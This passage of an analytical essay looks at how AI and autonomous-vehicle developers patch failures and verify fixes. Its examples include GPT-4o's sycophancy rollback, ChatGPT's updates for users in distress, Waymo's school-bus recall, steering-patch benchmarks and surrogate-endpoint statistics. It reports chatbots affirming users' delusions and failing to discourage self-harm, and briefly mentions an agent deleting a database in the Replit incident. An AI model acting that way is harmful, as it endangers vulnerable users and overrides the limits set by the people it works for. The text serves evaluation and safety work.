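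The company then changed how it decides on releases. The tests that could block a release had mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help. The company now promised to block releases over problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. Unlike the rollback, these changes also apply to later models, but they depend on managers being willing to delay a model that users like.

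The rollback restored an older version of GPT-4o, so it could not fix problems that version already had. Adam Raine died about two weeks before the April update, so all of his conversations with ChatGPT predate it, and the rollback did not address the behaviour his parents allege.

### The October 2025 update for users in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the model's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 70,000 and 150,000 people, respectively, for every 100 million weekly users.

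OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points would be false alarms.

The company measured the improvement in three ways. The first two compared the new version with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. In the third, clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.

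| Area | Reduction in poor responses, real traffic | Compliance on hard tests | Reduction in poor responses, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, which favours any new model. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is safer. The bias here was weaker, since the August model still passed 27% of the cases.

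The traffic figures avoid this bias, so the 65% reduction is better evidence. Even so, if ten in every 100 such conversations had contained a poor response before, three or four still would. The retraining may not account for the whole reduction, because OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

All these figures measure whether ChatGPT's responses met OpenAI's guidelines, for instance by recognising distress, not affirming a delusion and suggesting human help. They do not show whether the person called the hotline or recovered. Someone might ignore an excellent reply, or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards, and ChatGPT's figures would improve while the person remained in danger. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the responses, so it is uncertain what a good reply is.

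To measure outcomes, OpenAI would have to follow up with users who agreed to it or link chats to health records, which would raise privacy problems. The outside estimate by Mengesha and colleagues is not a substitute, because it relies on OpenAI's own figures for how well its models respond.

The update had few visible side effects. Scores rose in 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content and fell in the other, extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. On about 4,000 short factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. This increase is probably not due to chance, though an unrelated change in the same release could have caused it. The addendum contains no test of over-refusal, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT had started treating people as ill because of harmless remarks, such as mentioning a sad film.

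### Waymo and the school buses

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, film cars that pass illegally, so they provide a record, independent of Waymo, of what its driverless taxis did after a patch. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the fault arose. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. As with GPT-4o, the fault came from a combination, here of a new prediction method and an older feature that had not caused this problem before.

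Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The Austin Independent School District counted more violations than that. Its letter to federal regulators listed 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place.

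Those five are weak evidence against the fix. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the 19 violations ran from 19 August to 14 November, all before Waymo had finished installing the fix. The five do show that Waymo reassured the district too early. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of the 19 violations, and some of those may have had another cause.

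The violations continued after the fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January 2026, five more in about nine weeks. The rate fell from 1.5 a week to roughly 0.6. School holidays explain part of that drop, but the fix probably helped too.

At least one later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes it. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Correcting the September fault could not have prevented this, because the car had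 stopped properly and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo would have had to change something other than the driving software, perhaps by requiring a second opinion before a car passes a bus.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another violation on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since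 March. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

A fix may have helped even if most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, and the new inquiry came almost a year after that date. If there were ten violations in those nine weeks and 12 in the following 50, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly 80%. The regulator needs to know how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period, as well as how often they passed them.

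The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the morning and afternoon hours when children ride school buses. Waymo refused, saying its updated software handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Yet Waymo did restrict its service while fixing other faults. In April 2026 it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a fix for cars that drove into flooded roads, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving until it could stop cars from entering closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice.

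A pause during bus hours would also have prevented the remote assistant's mistake, since no Waymo car would have been near the bus. The drawback is that some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Waymo's comparison with people has some basis, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But a temporary pause would still have been the better choice, because children were at risk and the fix was unproven.

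### How precisely a patch can hit its target

An ideal patch would stop the harmful behaviour however someone words the request, and change nothing else. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how close current methods come. They gave 15,314 harmful requests to eight open models, then selected 50 clear failures from each model, in which it had given usable help with something dangerous. Most of these 400 failures involved weapons or cyberattacks.

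For each failure tested, another model wrote 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five with the same alarming words. If the original was about making a pistol fire silently, the first kind might be a question about how to quieten a fan, and the second a question about when silencers were invented. A good patch should make the model refuse the original and its harmful variants but answer the harmless requests.

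Canesse and colleagues tested four kinds of steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs without changing its weights. AST always pushes the model towards refusing. CAST pushes only when the activity matches a certain pattern, and AdaSteer varies the strength according to how harmful the request appears. AlphaSteer learns an adjustment meant to have no effect on harmless requests. The main results cover 50 failures in each of four small models. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless ones answered.

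| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

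Every method made the models refuse far more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. AST blocked the most on two of the four models, but it left Gemma answering barely a quarter of the harmless requests. No method was best on all four, so a developer can't choose one based on its results on someone else's model.

Ordinary ability tests may miss this damage. After CAST, Llama's score on MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, fell by only 0.07 percentage points, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points.

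Even the methods with the best results can wrongly refuse many requests, because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that for every harmful request of a certain type, users send 1,000 harmless ones that resemble it. On Qwen, AlphaSteer would then cause about 84 extra wrongful refusals for each harmful request it newly blocked, and AST would cause about 570. Either rate might be acceptable for blocking requests about nerve agents, but would be hard to justify for blocking rude jokes.

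Canesse and colleagues used a grader that agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 92.6% of a sample, so grading errors are too small to explain the larger losses. However, the scores count any harmful request that the model doesn't refuse as a failure, even if its answer is safe. Steering small open models may also be cruder than the retraining and filters that large companies use, so the percentages should not be applied to commercial chatbots, although the testing method would work for any kind of patch.

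### When one patch undoes another

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) studied patches that a company could send to customers between major releases. Each patch is a string of 50 vectors that the customer's system places before the user's text. It works rather like an instruction, but consists of numbers found by training instead of words. For Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta, a patch took 1.7 hours to train and reduced a measure of toxic language by 69%, compared with 73% for an adapter with about 200 times as many trainable numbers.

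Combining patches was less reliable. On a measure of openly gendered language, the model scored 0.34 with no patch and 0.008 with a patch against gender bias. When Arif and colleagues then added a patch against toxic language, the score rose to 0.28, undoing most of the first patch's effect. When they applied the patches in the opposite order, the score was 0.056.

The toxic rate stayed at zero with the patches in either order, so the interference damaged only the protection against bias. A developer who tested the combined patches only for toxic language would have missed the damage.

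Ten patches make 45 pairs and can be applied in more than three million orders, so a developer cannot test every arrangement. Training one patch on both bias and toxicity avoids the question of order. When Arif and colleagues tried this, the combined patch was a compromise. Its bias score of 0.124 and toxic rate of 1.6% were each worse than the result from the patch made for that problem alone.

### Quick patches and general retraining

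When hundreds of millions of people use a product, a crude patch on Sunday night is better than an excellent one in three months, so OpenAI was right to change GPT-4o's instructions before it understood the cause. But narrow patches shouldn't be the only fix, because reworded requests get past them, they block some harmless use, and they can interfere with one another. Retraining is the only patch in the table that could make the model itself behave well in situations nobody has listed.

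Retraining is not always the careful option, though. The GPT-4o update was a round of retraining, and Waymo's fault appeared after a general software improvement. A broad change creates more ways for old and new parts of a system to interact badly, so it needs broader tests than a narrow patch, including tests for faults the developer believes it fixed long ago.

Fixes may disappear when the developer trains a new model. A learned prefix like those of Arif and colleagues fits one model's internal representations, so the next model needs a new prefix. Written instructions can be reused, but the new model may follow them differently. Changes to the weights are lost if the developer starts from a new base model, unless the developer includes the old training cases in the new training. Filters and product limits are the most likely to survive because they are outside the model.

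ChatGPT traffic suggests that this kind of loss happens in practice. OpenAI trained against emotional reliance and delusions in October 2025, but Williams and colleagues later found both problems more often in real use of GPT-5.4 than of GPT-5.2. The comparison can't show how much of the October improvement was lost, because the October figures came from different graders and rates vary from week to week.

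A sensible sequence is to apply the quick patch first, retrain on a varied set of scenarios, and keep the patch until the retrained model behaves well without it. Confirming this can take a very large number of trials when the failure is rare. The developer should also store the scenarios with a note of why each patch exists, so that whoever trains the next model can reuse them. If the fault returns, a filter left in place can hide it, because users never see the replies it blocks. Developers therefore need to test each new model with its filters both on and off.

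## Checking a fix without waiting for the next harm

A developer can check a fix for a common fault by seeing whether the fault becomes less frequent. Checking a fix for a rare failure this way would mean waiting for more people to be hurt, and even then a drop in the number of cases might be due to chance.

### How many conversations a proof takes

Suppose a failure occurred once in 100,000 conversations before the fix. By the rule of three, 300,000 conversations without a failure after it would show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, but not by how much.

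To show that the rate has halved, the developer has to compare two counts that both vary by chance. Let *m* be the number of failures expected in the sample from before the fix. If the rate has halved, *m*/2 are expected in an equally large sample afterwards. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, and the square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about 1/2, however large the count is. The difference between two such square roots therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.71.

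A test with a 5% false alarm rate, looking for a change in either direction, requires a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in total:

√*m* − √(*m*/2) = 2.80 × 0.71

0.293 √*m* ≈ 1.98

*m* ≈ 46.

At one failure per 100,000 conversations, the developer needs 4.6 million conversations to see 46 failures, and another 4.6 million after the fix. A more effective fix takes fewer conversations to confirm. If it removes 90% of failures, the same formula gives about eight expected failures before the fix, though the approximation is rough for such small counts.

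If a failure occurs once in 100 million conversations, the developer would need 300 million conversations without a failure to check the fix. Showing that the fix halved the failure rate would take 4.6 billion conversations before it and another 4.6 billion after. The busiest chatbots could supply that many, but about 23 more failures would occur after the fix, which is unacceptable if each one could kill someone.

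### Grader errors at low rates

These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader instead wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will raise about 100 false alarms for one true case in every 100,000 conversations. Halving the failure rate then reduces the expected number of flags only from 101 to 100.5, and detecting that change takes about 630 million conversations with the fix and as many without it.

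Even this assumes that the grader makes exactly as many mistakes on the new model as on the old one. If the new model's style raised the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.101%, the number of flags would rise to 101.5, and a fix that halved the harm would appear to have increased it.

A stricter grader raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases, a trade-off that OpenAI acknowledges in its monitoring of conversations about mental health. It is usually better to let the grader flag too much and have people read what it flags. They would read about 4,600 of 4.6 million conversations, which a small team could manage. The reviewers should not know which model wrote each reply, and they need to read some unflagged conversations to estimate how many failures the grader misses.

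Closer monitoring can distort the comparison too. Hammad and colleagues describe how doctors find more side effects in patients they examine more often. A company that searches harder after an incident may likewise find more failures even if its fix is working. It can avoid this by running the same search on stored conversations from before the fix.

### Measuring a step on the way to harm

Developers can test a fix with fewer conversations by measuring a more common precursor, such as a model endorsing a user's delusion, instead of the injury that might follow. If the model does this once in 1,000 conversations, showing that the rate has halved takes 46,000 conversations with the fix and 46,000 without it.

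*Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, which scores how strongly each reply validates delusional content. In a check by five trained annotators, agreement on the study's safety measures ranged from 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between two AI graders' scores for whole conversations, but only 0.49 between clinicians' and automated ratings of single exchanges. These two figures are not directly comparable because single exchanges are harder to judge, but agreement between two models is still weak evidence that either is right.

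Besides being measured accurately, the precursor must lie on the path to the harm, and changing it must change the harm. The statistician Prentice proposed a strict version of this requirement for medical trials in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the substitute must capture all of the treatment's effect on the real outcome. For a chatbot, conversations with the same degree of endorsement should therefore lead to harm equally often, whichever version of the model took part. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

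A fix can reduce a precursor and still increase harm if it also affects people in another way. Suppose 1,000 endorsements of delusions lead to ten injuries. A new model endorses half as many, which prevents five injuries. But it also ends emotional conversations abruptly, and eight people who would otherwise have been safe hurt themselves. Endorsements have halved, but injuries have risen from ten to thirteen. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) explains that a treatment can improve a measure that is itself good for patients and still leave them worse off.

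### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People have died because of the surrogate paradox. Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The link also had a plausible mechanism because, according to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Drugs that suppressed them therefore seemed likely to save lives.

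A small trial of one such drug, lorcainide, had already produced a warning sign. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that, of the patients examined in the sixth week, 2 of the 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of the 34 on a placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients given the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 given the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia and said they had not designed the trial to evaluate survival.

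The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, counted deaths. It tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that the FDA had already approved encainide and flecainide for some rhythm disorders, and that their manufacturers estimated more than 200,000 people were taking them.

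The doctors recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had frequent extra beats and few or no symptoms. They first used portable heart monitors to check whether one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats, and one did in 1,727 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the substitute measure in every patient the trial compared.

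After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about two and a half. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, reported in Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo.

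Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, discuss possible reasons for the harm, including that the drugs slow the heart's electrical signal, which may let it circle back and trigger the muscle again. They also report that the later trial of moricizine had similar results. Maloney notes that beta blockers, a different class of heart drug, improved survival in patients like these, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. Doctors who judged drugs by their effect on extra beats could therefore have preferred a harmful drug to a helpful one.

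Individual case reports would probably not have revealed the danger, because heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly without any drug.

### Applying the lesson to compliance scores

A developer who retrains a model until a grader approves of its replies is much like a doctor who adjusts treatment until the heart recording looks normal. OpenAI's compliance scores for conversations with people in distress are this kind of substitute measure.

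A model's replies can improve on one safety measure and get worse on another. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models the conversation histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Judged only on delusions, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was one of the safest in the study. It showed delusion-linked behaviour in about 13% of its replies, compared with 86% in the original transcripts. But when users spoke of harming themselves or others, it discouraged them in only 5% of replies, whereas the original chatbots did so in 25%.

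Developers should therefore track several precursors, including any that the fix might make worse. They also need to count real outcomes at least once, as CAST did. A randomised study of consenting users would be too small to show an effect on deaths, but it could show whether users make fewer hospital visits when the model endorses delusions less often.

The problem is smaller for agents. In a re-creation of the Replit incident, a program can check whether the database still exists, so the test measures the harm directly.

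### Replaying the original case

Replaying the conversation state from an incident greatly reduces the number of trials needed to check a fix. If the model fails once in 1,000 attempts from that state, showing that the fix has halved the rate takes about 46,000 replays with the fix and 46,000 without it. Showing the same thing in ordinary use could take billions of conversations if the state is rare enough.

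The old model has to go through the same replays as the new one, because its results can improve without any fix. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o, it showed delusion-linked behaviour in 50% of replies, compared with 86% in the original transcripts, even though GPT-4o had written most of those too. The researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, so new replies were likely to be better on average. Their replay also lacked the memory and system instructions of the original product. GPT-5.4 scored 16%, and its improvement is therefore better measured from 50% than from 86%.

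The replay should also include as much of the conversation as possible. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%.

A model trained on the original case can easily get a perfect score on it, so testers also need similar cases, such as the harmful variants and harmless lookalikes in PatchBench. As with any held-out test, these cases should differ from the training cases in setting as well as wording, and the people who write them should not have seen the training data.

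### Keeping the case as a permanent test

Software engineers keep a test for every bug they have fixed and run it on each new version, because old bugs return. They call this regression testing. OpenAI similarly added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for later models after its October 2025 update for users in distress.

The new tests soon proved useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published less than six weeks after the update, reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model in both areas. OpenAI found a larger setback in August 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users. In those tests, 9.9% of the model's replies broke OpenAI's self-harm policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it was replacing.

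A permanent test gradually loses value as developers use it. Even if nobody trains on the cases, a team that tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score will partly be selecting for luck. To limit this, the team can use half the cases during development and open the rest only before a release. OpenAI warns that its graders and test sets change, so scores from older reports are generally not comparable with newer ones. The developer should rerun the previous model with the current grader each time.

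### Releasing in stages

A company can give a new model to a small share of users first and compare them with users of the old one. This captures real behaviour that no test set contains, and it limits the number of people exposed to a bad fix.

But it is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the old model fails once in 100,000 conversations, the new one fails twice as often, and each handles a million conversations during the trial. The expected number of failures is 10 for the old model and 20 for the new one. By the calculation above, the comparison would miss the doubling slightly more than half the time. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 report that its early trials had "wide error bars" for this reason.

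A controlled test of GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated users showed a threefold increase in bad replies about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or safeguards elsewhere in ChatGPT may have compensated. The trial with real users may also have been too small to detect the change. Until a company can rule that out, it should give more weight to the increase in the controlled test than to the absence of a visible increase among real users.

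Staged release is also easy to misuse. A company that checks the results every day and expands the release as soon as they look good will approve some bad models by chance. It should decide in advance how long the trial will last and what result would stop it.

### Published forecasts and outside checks

A developer can make its claims easier to check by publishing the failure rate it expects after the fix, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT. Without a recorded prediction, their large error on calculator hacking might have gone unnoticed. A company could still cheat by predicting a rate so high that any result would look good, or by changing the grader after release. It should commit to a grader in advance and count forecasts as errors whether they are too high or too low.

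Outsiders can also test the fix. Moore and colleagues got their transcripts directly from users, so they did not need a company's permission to look for failures. But the 18 people who supplied them cannot represent all users. The grader, an OpenAI model, agreed with human judgements only 78% of the time and may have favoured other OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google both gave grants for the work.

CAST had a stronger arrangement, in which a safety board independent of the investigators and the drug companies reviewed results during the trial. That is why the trial ended before more patients died. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, propose independent safety evaluation of health chatbots after release, along with reporting of harmful events, though they describe their framework as partly anticipatory. A board for AI releases would need separate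 results for each version and the authority to stop a rollout. It should also keep some test cases secret, because any case it gives the developer could end up in the next model's training data.
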